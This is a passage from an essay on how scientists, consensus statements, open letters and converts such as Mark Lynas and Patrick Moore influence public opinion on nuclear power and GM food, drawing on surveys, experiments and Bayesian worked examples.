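In *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy*, the political scientists Stanley Rothman and S. Robert Lichter (1987) compared scientists' and journalists' attitudes, news coverage of nuclear energy in the United States, and what the public believed scientists thought. They concluded that journalists' political outlook influenced the coverage, and that the coverage partly caused the public's mistaken idea of scientists' views.

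In *Nuclear Power The Decision Makers Speak*, Cohen and Lichter report that 95% of 279 energy scientists surveyed supported nuclear power and 70% wanted to develop it rapidly. About one in five thought the risks unacceptable. Cohen and Lichter attribute the public's growing opposition to media criticism, fuelled by a "small but highly vocal minority" of anti-nuclear scientists. After the Chernobyl accident, Lichter and Rothman complained in *Whose 'expert' views on nuclear power?* that the evening news was again featuring longtime critics who were unlikely to speak for most of the energy community.

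A 95% majority can look like an even split if a programme interviews one scientist from each side. The listener in the worked example would end up 69% sure of safety after hearing that programme, but almost certain if he heard twenty assessors, nineteen of whom called the technology safe. (Real scientists read the same studies and train in the same departments, so their verdicts are less independent than this assumes, and nineteen of them should count for less than nineteen separate tests.)

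Rothman and Lichter have stronger evidence that the public misjudged the experts than that press coverage was the cause. Surveys and analyses of news coverage can show that reporters favoured critics, but not how many people would have judged the experts correctly under different coverage. The public had also just watched the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A later section covers the effect of press coverage on opinion itself.

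It also matters who counts as an expert. In October 1980 the researchers sent a questionnaire to 472 people with influence over nuclear policy. Among those they called outside experts, 95% of those who replied backed nuclear power. But this group included consultants at major firms serving the nuclear industry, whom a sceptical listener might well see as interested parties.

Some opponents of nuclear power don't base their view on what scientists say. Among the 12 leaders of activist groups who answered the questionnaire, 83% called moral considerations very important to decisions about nuclear power, and only 33% said that of scientific ones, though percentages from so small a group are rough. Cohen and Lichter concluded that findings about cost and safety would not convince such people. Someone can accept an engineer's estimate of the risk of an accident and still object to leaving dangerous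 waste to later generations.

### Scientists who gave warnings

Individual scientists have also tried to alarm the public, sometimes to their own detriment. The Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power, paid John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin to study the health effects of radiation at the Livermore laboratory in California. In 1969 they began to warn that the permitted dose was far too high. By 1970 they estimated that it would cause 32,000 extra cancer deaths a year if the whole population received it, and they called for a tenfold cut. The commission replied that reactors exposed the public to far less than that dose.

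Officials responded to the warning. In 1971 the commission proposed much tighter limits on what reactors could release. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences later estimated fewer deaths than the warning had, but agreed that the permitted dose was higher than it needed to be. It is unclear whether the warning changed public opinion, because pollsters only began asking about nuclear power regularly in the mid-1970s. At that point, most Americans still favoured building more plants.

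In August 1998, Árpád Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Research Institute in Aberdeen, said on British television that GM potatoes carrying a snowdrop gene had slowed rats' growth and weakened their immune systems. The institute suspended him within days. The following year the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, judged his experiments too flawed to support his conclusion, while other scientists defended him in the press.

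That autumn, Monsanto's pollster reported a fall in British support for GM food. Pusztai's broadcast was one of several possible causes from that summer, and the pollster's memo doesn't separate their effects.

In September 2012 Gilles-Éric Séralini, a biologist at the University of Caen in France, published a two-year study of 200 rats. He reported that rats fed a GM maize, or the weedkiller it was designed to tolerate, developed more tumours and died earlier. Newspapers around the world printed photographs of the rats. Critics noted that he used only ten rats of each sex per group, from a strain that often develops tumours anyway. The journal retracted the paper in 2013, and another journal republished it the next year.

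Séralini's study appeared seven weeks before Californians voted on Proposition 37, a measure to label GM food. If the study alarmed them, support for the measure should have risen, but it held steady at first and then fell. Support is only a rough gauge of alarm, because some Californians may have grown more worried about GM food without changing their view of the law. In France, a 2012 poll found 79% of people worried that they might be eating GM food, but one poll can't show whether that number had gone up.

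None of the three cases, then, provides a clean measurement of what one scientist's warning did to public opinion.

### Discussions at science festivals

The most striking shift in opinion comes from researchers who had time to answer questions. In October 2018 and May 2019, they talked with 175 volunteers in small groups for 10 to 30 minutes at science festivals in Strasbourg and Paris, and they published the results in 2020.

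The researchers began with a book that offers 200 proofs that the Earth is not a spinning ball. Participants could not refute its arguments but still believed that the Earth is round. The researchers used this to point out how much participants already relied on scientists. They then explained how kinds of evidence differ in strength, from rumours to reviews that combine many studies. They asked participants to guess how much research there was on vaccines and GM food, told them what scientists had concluded, and answered objections. GM food took up most of the time because participants knew little about it.

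Before and after the discussion, participants rated the safety of GM food and the benefits of vaccines. Higher scores mean a more favourable view.

| Festival | Volunteers | Scale | GM food before | GM food after | Vaccines before | Vaccines after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strasbourg | 103 | 1 to 7 | 3.55 | 5.29 | 5.61 | 6.13 |
| Paris | 72 | 1 to 6 | 3.26 | 4.63 | 5.10 | 5.31 |

Opinion on GM food shifted by nearly one standard deviation at both festivals, about eight times the average effect of telling people that scientists agree on a fact. In Paris, where the researchers could match each person's answers, 46 of the 72 participants moved towards the scientists' view of GM food and three moved away from it. Opinion on vaccines had less room to improve, because most participants already thought well of them.

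Explanation seems to have caused much of the change in opinion. The researchers introduced themselves as non-experts and told participants to check the facts online rather than take their word for it. In Paris, people who trusted scientists more at the start were no more likely to change their minds about GM food, and the discussion did not significantly raise trust. But trust averaged about 80%, so there may have been too few distrustful people to reveal a difference. The researchers also told everyone about the scientific consensus, which encourages people to defer even when the speaker claims no authority.

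Conversation has an advantage over a leaflet because the speaker can find out what is bothering the listener. Some participants had confused GM crops with pesticides, and others asked whether the scientists behind the research had conflicts of interest. The researchers could address each point as it came up. In Frewer and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, participants received information without anyone to respond to their concerns, and their attitudes did not change. Conversation didn't persuade everyone, though. The researchers noticed that environmental activists reacted most negatively to the consensus on GM food.

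The volunteers had selected themselves. People who go to science festivals tend to be more interested in science, better educated and more deferential to scientists than the general public, and these people had also chosen to attend a workshop. In Strasbourg, the median participant was between 15 and 18 years old. Participants there did not know beforehand that the workshop would cover GM food, so they are less likely to have come because of their views on it. But a shopper who avoids both GM food and science festivals might react quite differently.

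The lack of a control group is a more serious problem. Everyone took part in the discussion, so we can't tell how their answers would have changed without it. Some participants may have given the second answer they thought the researchers wanted, particularly after hearing them argue for it, although the Strasbourg volunteers put unsigned papers in a ballot box. The researchers could have dealt with much of this by randomly assigning half the groups to discuss another topic first, then asking their views on GM food before they discussed it. They could also have given some participants the arguments without mentioning the consensus, to separate the effect of the arguments from deference to the consensus.

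They didn't contact the volunteers again either, so the shift may have faded by the following week. Jonathon McPhetres and colleagues (2019) measured attitudes over a longer period in a learning experiment, and found that people became more positive about GM food as they learned more about it.

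## National academies, open letters and other statements of consensus

Someone who hears two scientists disagree about GM food can't tell whether the field is evenly split or one of them is almost alone. National academies of science try to settle this by appointing panels of specialists, who review the research and publish the conclusions they can all accept. Communication researchers use the term "consensus message" for a short statement that most relevant scientists, or a body speaking for them, agree on a finding.

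In May 2016, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published a report on GM crops. Its panel of 20 experts found "no substantiated evidence" that the GM crops on the market posed a different risk to human health from conventionally bred ones. Six weeks later, more than 100 Nobel laureates signed an open letter condemning Greenpeace's campaign against GM crops. The laureates had not reviewed the evidence together, and some had won their prizes for literature or economics. In 2013, more than 300 members of a European network of scientists had signed a statement that there was no consensus on GM safety. Like some of the laureates, many of them worked in unrelated fields.

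### The gateway belief model

The gateway belief model is the theory that learning what scientists agree on changes people's own beliefs, which in turn changes how much they worry and how much they support policies. Psychologists developed it for climate change. At least 97% of climate scientists have concluded that humans are changing the climate, but only 12% of Americans put the figure at 90% or higher.

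*The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015) tested the gateway belief model on 1,104 Americans. Participants estimated the share of climate scientists who agree, and rated their own beliefs, worry and support for public action, all on scales from 0 to 100. Most then saw the 97% figure as a sentence, a pie chart or a metaphor, while a small control group did not. Afterwards everyone answered the same questions again, and the researchers estimated each link in the model.

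| Change | Effect, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Seeing the message | Estimate of scientists' agreement rises 12.8 |
| Estimate rises one point | Belief that the climate is changing rises 0.12 |
| Estimate rises one point | Belief that humans are the cause rises 0.15 |
| Estimate rises one point | Worry rises 0.07 |
| Belief that the climate is changing rises one point | Worry rises 0.07, support for action 0.08 |
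| Belief that humans are the cause rises one point | Worry rises 0.13, support for action 0.08 |
| Worry rises one point | Support for action rises 0.19 |

Multiplying along the chain gives the effect of the message at each stage. A rise of 12.8 points in the estimate adds about 1.5 points to the belief that the climate is changing (12.8 × 0.12) and 1.9 points to the belief that humans are the cause. Worry rises by about 1.3 points, partly through those two beliefs. Support for action then rises by only half a point:

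(1.5 × 0.08) + (1.9 × 0.08) + (1.3 × 0.19) ≈ 0.5

Participants' initial estimates averaged 67%. On these figures, even a message that raised the average to 97% would add only about 1.2 points to support for action.

The later links are also less certain than the first. The researchers randomly chose who saw the message, but not whose estimate would rise. An agreeable participant might move all her answers toward what she thinks the researchers want. A mediation analysis, which estimates the path by which a message has its effect, would then wrongly attribute the change in her beliefs to her new estimate. A safer test compares everyone who saw the message with everyone who did not, and in this experiment it showed no significant difference in belief that the climate is changing or in support for action. The law professor Dan Kahan took this as evidence that the gateway was an illusion. Van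 der Linden's team blamed the small control group, which had 115 people against 989 who saw a message.

Later studies were larger. *The Gateway Belief Model* repeated the experiment with 6,301 Americans, and *The gateway belief model* (2025) repeated it in China. Both found that changes in people's estimates of scientific agreement predicted changes in the later steps of the model. *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025) pooled nine studies with 12,975 participants in total and found significant effects on every outcome, including support for public action.

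Direct comparisons still give less reason to expect an effect on support for policy. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) compared 10,527 participants who either did or did not read the 97% message. The message raised estimates of agreement by 0.47 standard deviations and beliefs about climate change by 0.06 to 0.10, but had no direct effect on support for action. If the true effect on support is as small as the multiplication above suggests, even an experiment of this size could easily fail to detect it.

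### Why beliefs change less than estimates

The meta-analysis *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* found that telling people about a scientific consensus raised their estimates of scientists' agreement by 0.55 standard deviations, but their belief in the facts by only 0.12. Most of its 43 experiments concerned climate change, but eight concerned GM food, with similar effects of 0.56 and 0.16. The effect on belief was small but consistent, with a predicted range of 0.04 to 0.20 for a new experiment. However, in the few experiments whose researchers had registered their plans in advance, the effect on belief averaged 0.08, which chance alone could explain.

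Some of the 0.55 probably reflects memory more than persuasion. Participants read that 97% of scientists agree and, minutes later, have to say what percentage agree, so they can repeat the figure without believing it. *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement* (Myers, Maibach and colleagues, 2015) found that messages with a number raised estimates more than messages without one. Participants who read only that "an overwhelming majority" of climate scientists agreed gave no higher estimates than people who had read no message.

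The message may also tell people little that is new to them. Before reading it, participants in the 43 experiments typically thought about 69% of scientists agreed. In an American experiment on GM food, people said on average that they would call it a consensus if about 62% of scientists agreed. Someone with typical answers to both questions already thinks a consensus exists, and learns only that it is larger than she thought. The same Americans agreed only "somewhat" that people should update their views to match the scientific consensus.

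People also draw conclusions about the scientists. Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from and about scientists*, asked 847 Americans to imagine surveys in which 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed that humans cause climate change. On average, each extra point of agreement raised participants' own belief by 0.24 points, their rating of the majority's skill by 0.15 points and their rating of its bias by 0.11 points. Participants seem to have considered both that near-unanimous experts might be right and that they might be biased. About a quarter of participants believed less in human-caused climate change at 99% agreement than at 50%.

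Bayes' rule shows how one message can both persuade a listener and make him more suspicious of its source. Suppose he thinks there is a 30% chance that the scientists in a field would declare a technology safe whatever the evidence. If they are honest, there is a 90% chance that they will agree almost unanimously that it is safe when it is, and a 2% chance when it is not. The table shows how he should respond to news of such agreement.

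| Listener's confidence that the technology is safe | Confidence after the news | Suspicion of the scientists after the news |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 92% | 37% |
| 20% | 43% | 69% |

If the doubter in the second row had not suspected the scientists at all, the same news would have raised his confidence to 92%. Instead, his confidence rises by about a third as much, and he will give less weight to the field's next announcement.

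Some researchers worry that consensus messages can backfire, because people who feel pushed to accept a view may resent the pressure and hold their own view more firmly. Psychologists call this resentment reactance. In *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*, Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022) pooled 20 experiments with 19,200 participants. They found that conservatives may feel reactance, but they found no evidence that the messages backfire overall.

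### Four real messages about GM food

Most of these experiments used slogans the researchers wrote, such as "97% of climate scientists agree". It is less clear how the public responds to the long, cautiously worded reports that national academies publish. *Open Questions in Scientific Consensus Messaging Research*, by Landrum and Slater, discusses an experiment in which Landrum and two other colleagues tested shortened versions of real documents about GM food.

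The researchers recruited 485 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and randomly gave each person one of five texts. One summarised the National Academies' report and explained how the panel had reviewed hundreds of studies and how other experts had checked its work. Another summarised the laureates' letter. Two presented the opposing case: the European network's statement that no consensus existed, and an article accusing members of the Academies' panel of conflicts of interest. The control group read a short history of baseball.

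The researchers wanted to know how people already felt about GM food, but worried that asking outright would affect later answers. So they hid a question about buying food with a "non-GMO" label among nine others about shopping habits, such as using coupons. After the reading, they asked how risky and unhealthy participants thought GM food was, and what percentage of scientists working in relevant fields considered it as safe as other food.

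Participants understood the texts. 95% of those who read about the Academies' report and 83% of those who read the laureates' letter took the text to mean that GM food on the market is safe. Participants also rated these two texts as more representative of the scientific community than the two opposing ones, by about half a point on a six-point scale. They rated the laureates almost exactly as representative as the Academies' panel, although only the panel had reviewed the evidence. This suggests to organisers of open letters, including the AI letters covered in a later section, that readers can take the views of famous signatories as a scientific consensus.

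None of the four texts significantly changed how worried people were about GM food or their estimates of how many scientists thought it safe, which averaged about 60% in the control group. Participants' shopping habits predicted their worry far better than the text they had read. People who often bought non-GMO food also found the two reassuring texts less convincing and less representative of scientists.

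The researchers concluded that the experiment did not support consensus messaging and pointed instead to motivated reasoning, in which people judge evidence by whether it supports what they already believe. The results on shopping habits are consistent with that explanation, but they could have another. A shopper who thinks she has good reasons to avoid GM food will doubt any source that calls it safe, even if she is trying to be accurate. People also differ in whom they accept as an expert, as a later section discusses.

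The experiment was also too small to show that the messages don't work. About 97 people read each text. If a message had the meta-analysis's average effect on belief, 0.12 standard deviations, a comparison between two groups of that size would detect it only about 13% of the time. Adjusting for shopping habits, as the researchers did, raises that chance only slightly. They would have needed roughly 1,090 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting such an effect. With 97, they could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. The experiment therefore makes a large effect on worry unlikely, but it is consistent with the small effect that other studies have found.

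The texts also gave no percentage, which may explain why estimates of agreement did not rise. Landrum and Slater think the problem lies partly in the question, since a reader who learns that a distinguished panel has reached a conclusion has no reason to pick a new number between 0 and 100. In another experiment, Toby Bolsen and James Druckman described a climate report by 300 experts without giving a percentage, then asked whether most scientists agree. People who had read the description were more likely to say yes.

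Landrum and Slater prefer messages that explain how scientists reached their conclusion. A figure of 97% agreement can make readers wonder what the other 3% know, and can make a scientific finding sound like the result of a vote. Their concern about accuracy is reasonable, but messages with numbers have done better in experiments. A communicator could report the percentage and then describe the review behind it.

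*Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* found that a consensus message could change beliefs about the safety of GM food. An earlier test by Graham Dixon, using a consensus figure of 90%, had found no effect. The true effects are small, so some experiments will miss them by chance, but the experiments also differed in their audiences. Consensus messages seem to work best when scientists really agree, the audience does not already know it, and the audience trusts whoever reports it.

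### What the audience already knows

Lyons, Mérola and colleagues (2023), in *When experts matter*, tested consensus messages about GM food and vaccines in a national sample of 5,087 Spaniards. The GM messages had modest effects. They made people more likely to think that scientists agreed and that GM food was safe, and reduced support for a ban. None of the vaccine messages changed beliefs about vaccines.

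The most likely reason is that the GM messages had more false beliefs to correct. *Partisanship and anti-elite worldviews as correlates of science and health beliefs*, which uses the same sample, reports that false beliefs about GM food were particularly widespread. Most people have heard doctors recommend vaccines since childhood, so those who still object have usually heard about the consensus and rejected it. Većkalov and colleagues found a similar pattern on climate change, where messages had more effect on people who were less familiar with them and had underestimated the agreement more. Lyons and colleagues also found that stating a higher level of agreement did not consistently increase the effect, which would make sense if many people care mainly about whether a consensus exists.

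Research on vaccines has produced mixed results. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* reports an experiment in which a message raised the perceived consensus by about ten points without increasing support for vaccination. *Interventions Based on Social Norms Could Benefit From Considering Adversarial Information Environments* cites a large field study in the Czech Republic during the COVID-19 pandemic, where most people thought that only about half of doctors trusted the new vaccines, when about 90% did. Telling people the true figure raised vaccination by about four percentage points, and the difference lasted for the nine months of the study. The correction may have led people to act because they had badly misjudged a profession they could ask for advice in person.

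People may also need to know what a consensus is before they can learn much from one. *Boosting Understanding and Identification of Scientific Consensus* describes three experiments with more than 1,500 Americans who believed that GM food is worse for health or that humans are not the main cause of climate change. Some participants saw an infographic on why scientific agreement is informative and how to recognise it before reading a news article about what scientists had concluded. This worked better than the article alone for GM food, but the results for climate change were unclear.

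Aart van Stekelenburg, who led the research, suggested that Americans trust climate scientists less than biomedical scientists, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding ‘Scientific Consensus’ May Correct Misperceptions About GMOs, but Not Climate Change*. The 27-country test complicates this explanation, because its messages corrected estimates more among people with low trust in climate scientists. Those people's initial estimates were further off, however, and they may have accepted the figure without accepting the conclusion. Another possibility is that Americans who deny climate change have heard about the consensus for years, whereas many who worry about GM food never have. A published reply, *Letter to the Editors of Psychological Science* (2021), argued that the infographic approach is unlikely to correct false beliefs in most areas of science.

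### How much agreement is enough

Scientists agree less about nuclear power than about climate change. In a Pew survey of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, 65% favoured building more nuclear plants. The association's members come from every discipline and include people who are merely interested in science. In the older survey of energy scientists described in the previous section, 95% supported nuclear power. An advocate can therefore cite either figure, depending on whom he counts as a scientist. Both surveys also asked about policy, and engineers who agree on the chance of an accident can still disagree about whether new plants are worth their cost.

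Researchers tested the effect of the 65% figure on 1,634 Americans in an experiment published in 2026. Participants guessed what share of scientists, Democrats or Republicans supported expanding nuclear energy, saw the actual figure for that group, and guessed again. Those who saw the scientists' figure raised their guesses by about nine points more than the others did. But a mediation analysis linked this rise to slightly worse opinions of nuclear power and less trust in science. The researchers suggest that people may feel bad when they learn how far they misjudged scientists. It remains unclear whether the scientists' support helped or hurt, because another analysis of the same data linked rising guesses to better opinions, and no participants went without seeing a figure for comparison.

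Landrum and Slater describe a broader test, in which participants who read that 25% or 45% of scientists agreed on a claim thought it less certain than people who had read nothing about agreement. Figures of 65%, 85% and 95% made no significant difference. Citing a weak majority may therefore do little for a speaker's case, and revealing that only a minority of scientists share her view can harm it.

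Reporting that experts disagree seems to affect opinion about as much as reporting that they agree. A meta-analysis of 43 papers on scientific uncertainty found that reports of expert disagreement made attitudes less favourable by 0.12 standard deviations, the same size as the average effect of a consensus message on belief. People did not think less of the speaker for reporting the disagreement.

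This gives opponents of a consensus an incentive to organise open letters of their own. *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, a 2017 experiment, used a real petition reportedly signed by more than 31,000 American scientists who reject the consensus on global warming. Anyone with a science degree could sign, and the signatories are a tiny fraction of all the people with such degrees. The usual 97% message raised participants' estimates of agreement by about 20 points, but the gain disappeared when they also saw the petition. Warning them about the petition beforehand preserved part of the gain.

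In *The gateway (mis)belief model*, Logemann, Rode and colleagues (2025) reanalysed two experiments and found that misinformation works through the same chain in the opposite direction. It lowered estimates of scientific agreement, and lower estimates went with less support for action on climate change. The European network's statement on GM food had no such effect in the experiment with real messages, but that experiment would probably have missed a small effect.

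### How a consensus body loses authority

Opponents who cannot show that scientists disagree can attack the people who reported the agreement. In 2017 Sheldon Krimsky, a scholar of science policy, and Tim Schwab, a journalist, did this to the National Academies' panel on GM crops. They reported that six of its 20 members had received money from plant biotechnology companies in the three years before the study began, and that five held patents on GM organisms or methods of making them. None had ties to companies that opposed GM crops. The Academies defended the panel's work but tightened their rules on conflicts of interest in response to the criticism.

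In the Bayesian example above, a listener who was 80% sure that a technology was safe, and 30% suspicious of the scientists, became 92% sure when they agreed that it was safe. If the attack had first doubled his suspicion to 60%, the same agreement would have raised his confidence only to 86%. The attack would have halved the gain from 12 points to 6, even though he had learned nothing new about the technology from it.

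Krimsky and Schwab's article was one of the four texts in the experiment on GM food. Most of its readers took it to mean they should wait before judging whether GM food is safe, but they were not significantly more worried than people who had read about baseball. They rated its arguments slightly higher than the laureates', though chance could explain the gap. Nobody in this comparison read the Academies' own message first and the accusation afterwards, so the experiment does not show whether the accusation weakens the report's influence as intended, or how much of that influence depends on trust in the panel.

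Orchinik and colleagues gave some participants a paragraph about the long history of climate science and its methods. The paragraph improved their opinion of the skill of scientists in the majority and raised belief in human-caused climate change by about 2.4 points beyond the effect of the percentages. A similar paragraph about the institutions that limit bias did less, and neither noticeably reduced suspicion of bias. An academy might therefore gain more by explaining how its panel knows what it knows than by insisting on the panel's independence.

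The nuclear dispute has a clearer case of lost authority. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead a study of how likely a serious reactor accident was. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over the earlier commission's regulatory work, published the final version in October 1975 as the Reactor Safety Study, or WASH-1400. Supporters of nuclear power cited it as the authoritative answer, although it was an official study by one large team rather than a vote among scientists.

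Rasmussen's team traced the sequences of equipment failures and human mistakes that could melt a reactor's core, estimated the chance of each step, and combined them. If a pump and its backup each fail once in 100 attempts, and the failures are independent, both will fail once in 10,000 attempts. If one fire or careless repair can disable both, the real chance may be much higher. The team tried to allow for such common causes, but had little data on them. It estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 years of reactor operation. The executive summary, which most people read instead of the technical volumes, compared the danger from 100 reactors to that from falling meteorites.

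Critics in science and Congress challenged the figures, and the commission asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review them. In September 1978 Lewis's group praised the method but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group could not tell whether the estimated risk was too high or too low. It also said that the executive summary described the report poorly and made the risks sound better established than they were. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and stopped treating the overall risk estimate as reliable, though it kept using the study's methods.

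The commission's statement went against its own interests, and it did more damage than the same criticism from an environmental group could have done. Opponents of nuclear power no longer had to persuade anyone that their experts were better than Rasmussen's, because they could quote the body that had published his study. The study's method had survived review, but its comparison with meteorites had not, and that was the part the public was most likely to remember.

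It is impossible to say how much the withdrawal of the summary changed public opinion. The accident at Three Mile Island began ten weeks later, and polls taken after it cannot separate the effects of the two events.

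## Activists who changed sides and insiders who quit

The best-known activist to change sides in the GM dispute is Mark Lynas, a British environmental writer who had helped destroy trial plots of GM crops in the 1990s. In January 2013 he apologised for this at the Oxford Farming Conference and said he had been wrong about the science. Communication researchers call a speech like this, in which the speaker says they used to hold the opposite view, a conversion message.

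### Why a convert might persuade

One explanation is that converts seem honest. A campaigner who publicly changes sides has to admit a mistake and can expect to lose friends, allies and sometimes income, so listeners may conclude that the evidence persuaded him. A company's admission that its own product is unsafe can be credible for the same reason, because it also harms the speaker's interests.

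Two experiments from the 1970s fit this explanation. In 1973 Donald Dutton found that speakers who had abandoned a comfortable position earned more trust and shifted their audiences' opinions more than speakers who followed their organisation's line. In 1975 John Levine and Ronald Valle found that people rated a reformed alcoholic more favourably than a lifelong teetotaller as a speaker against drinking.

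The other explanation is that converts give better arguments. A convert usually describes what he used to believe and why he no longer does, so his speech is a two-sided message, which states the opposing case and then answers it. Several reviews have found that such messages persuade people more than one-sided messages do. Listeners may also pay closer attention to the reasons when an environmentalist unexpectedly defends GM crops.

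If converts persuade because they seem honest, a campaign needs a real convert, and the effect will disappear if listeners think he lost nothing by changing sides. If their arguments are what persuade, someone who has never changed her mind could achieve much the same by answering the objections herself.

### The experiment with Lynas's speech

*Conversion Messages and Attitude Change* (Lyons, Hasell and colleagues, 2019) tested the two explanations on 727 American adults in spring 2017. Each participant watched one of three clips from the Oxford speech, all in favour of GM crops. A title page introduced Lynas as a writer with two books on climate change.

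| Clip | Length | What Lynas says |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advocacy | 1 min 30 s | GM crops need less insecticide, benefit farmers in poor countries, are so popular that farmers have pirated them, and are safer and more precise than conventional breeding |
| Short conversion | 1 min 23 s | He used to believe the opposite on all four points, and found that these beliefs were myths |
| Long conversion | 3 min 15 s | The same, plus how he changed his mind: he relied on science when campaigning about climate change, realised he was rejecting it on GM crops, and read the research |

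Participants then answered five questions about GM food, such as whether they would be comfortable eating it and whether they would support a ban on growing it. The researchers combined the answers into a single attitude score. Participants also rated Lynas's credibility and the strength of his four arguments on seven-point scales.

Both conversion clips raised ratings of the arguments by 0.28 points compared with plain advocacy, so the long clip had a negligible advantage over the short one, even though it explained Lynas's change of mind in much more detail. Neither clip significantly changed ratings of his credibility.

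The researchers used a mediation analysis to connect these ratings with attitudes, and estimated that each extra point of argument strength was associated with a rise of 0.53 in the attitude score. Multiplying 0.28 by 0.53 gives an indirect effect of about 0.15, which is the part of the message's effect that passes through argument strength. The total effect also includes the path through credibility and the direct effect, which covers everything the two ratings do not explain.

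| Part of the effect on attitudes | Short conversion | Long conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Through argument strength | +0.146 | +0.147 |
| Through credibility | +0.001 | +0.006 |
| Direct effect | −0.063 | −0.024 |
| Total | +0.084 | +0.129 |

The attitude score had a standard deviation of 0.75, so the total effects are about 0.11 and 0.17 standard deviations. If 40% of people accepted GM food after the plain clip, between 44% and 47% would accept it after a conversion clip. The direct effects are small enough that they could be due to chance. If they are real, this may be because the conversion clips raised objections that viewers had forgotten or never heard.

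Lyons and colleagues did not report these totals or test whether they differ from zero. They tested only the separate paths, saying they wanted to know how conversion messages work. With about 200 people in each group, a total would have to reach roughly 0.15 before chance became an unlikely explanation, and neither is that large. *Can a Critic Who Becomes a Believer Sway Others?*, a summary from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which ran the study, quotes Lyons as saying that people who saw a conversion message had a more favourable attitude than those who saw a simple one, but the published analysis doesn't establish that.

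There are also weaknesses in the evidence that the clip changed attitudes by making the arguments seem stronger. As in the gateway belief experiments, random assignment supports only the first step, from the clip to the 0.28-point rise in argument strength. Participants gave their attitudes before they rated the arguments, so those who already liked GM food could have rated the arguments highly for that reason. The two measures also overlap, because one question about each argument asked whether it had made the participant feel confident about GM crops.

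### Did the experiment rule out the costly signal?

The paper's subtitle is "Strong Arguments, Not Costly Signals", but the experiment was a weak test of the signal. Just over 90% of people who saw a conversion said the speaker had changed his mind about GM crops, but so did 54% of the comparison group, who saw only plain advocacy. Perhaps people in the comparison group guessed it from his books on climate change, or had heard of him.

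The long clip raised the share who thought he had changed his mind by only 37 percentage points, which would dilute any effect of conversion on credibility. It raised his credibility by 0.13 points, which could easily be chance. If the whole increase came from people who would otherwise not have known about his conversion, the average increase among them would be about 0.35 points (0.13 ÷ 0.37), which is larger than the effect on argument strength. The experiment can't distinguish an effect of that size from zero.

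Even participants who didn't know about Lynas's conversion knew he was an environmentalist, and may have found his support for GM crops surprising. To isolate the effect of hearing this support from an environmentalist, the researchers would have needed another speaker, such as a seed company's spokeswoman, to make the same points. They would also have needed a clip in which someone who had always supported GM crops described and answered the four objections, to isolate the effect of the two-sided format. Without that clip, the arguments' higher ratings could come from answering objections, regardless of who answers them.

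The experiment also had no control group that saw no message, so it can't show how much any of the clips changed minds. It featured only one convert, on a subject that only about 19% of participants called very or extremely important and 8% said they knew a lot about. Lyons and colleagues suggest repeating the test on people with strong views, whom a campaign would most want a convert to reach.

A later study, *Re-Routing Persuasion* by Conlin, Kumble and colleagues, compared conversion messages with advocacy among American adults who said they were unvaccinated against COVID-19. The conversion messages improved attitudes to vaccination but did not directly reduce resistance to getting vaccinated. According to the University of Kansas's *Study shows narrative conversion messages boost attitudes about COVID vaccinations*, the researchers think that readers first noticed how similar the writer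 was to themselves, and then examined the arguments more closely. If so, people may listen to a convert because he understands what they believe, which a lifelong supporter might not. But this study, too, compared a two-sided conversion message with one-sided advocacy, so it can't show whether the effect came from the convert or from presenting both sides.

### Nuclear converts

Several well-known environmentalists have changed their minds about nuclear power, mostly because of climate change. Stewart Brand, who created the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a publication influential in the American counterculture, argued in 2005 that environmentalists should embrace it. In February 2010 he debated the question at the TED conference in California with Mark Jacobson, a Stanford engineer who favours wind and solar power. By a show of hands, about 75% of the audience supported nuclear power before the debate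 and about 65% afterwards.

The audience also heard Jacobson, so the drop doesn't show that Brand put people off. It does suggest that a convert's advantage, if he has one, can be too small to overcome a capable opponent. Neither experiment on conversion messages included an opponent.

In Robert Stone's 2013 documentary *Pandora's Promise*, several converts, including Brand and Lynas, explained why they now supported nuclear power. Stone had earlier made a critical film about nuclear weapons tests, and he said he had taken no money from the nuclear industry. Critics objected that most of his speakers had never been leading anti-nuclear campaigners, so they had given up less than the film implied.

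CNN broadcast the film that November. In Gallup's polls, American support for nuclear power fell from 57% in early 2013 to 51% in 2015, but a national trend can't show how the film affected the people who watched it.

Patrick Moore, a leading member of Greenpeace in its early years, condemned nuclear power stations in the 1970s as almost as dangerous as nuclear weapons. By 2005 he was urging the US Congress to support them. In April 2006 he argued for nuclear power in the *Washington Post* and became co-chair of the Clean and Safe Energy Coalition, which the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, had set up and funded. Greenpeace called him a paid spokesman.

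Moore publicly supported nuclear power before the coalition began, so the industry may have hired him for an opinion he held sincerely. Payment still weakens his endorsement, as it does that of any speaker the industry hires, and draws attention to how the industry chose him.

Suppose 100 well-known campaigners oppose a technology, and each independently has a 5% chance of changing sides if the technology is safe and a 1% chance if it is not. The table shows how confident a listener should be that the technology is safe if he was 80% sure beforehand.

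| What the listener hears | Chance of hearing it if the technology is safe | Chance if it is unsafe | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One particular campaigner, whom he already follows, has changed sides | 5% | 1% | 95% |
| The industry has found at least one convert among the 100 | 99% | 63% | 86% |
| The same, but payment tempts another 3% of campaigners to switch whatever the facts | Almost 100% | 98% | 80% |

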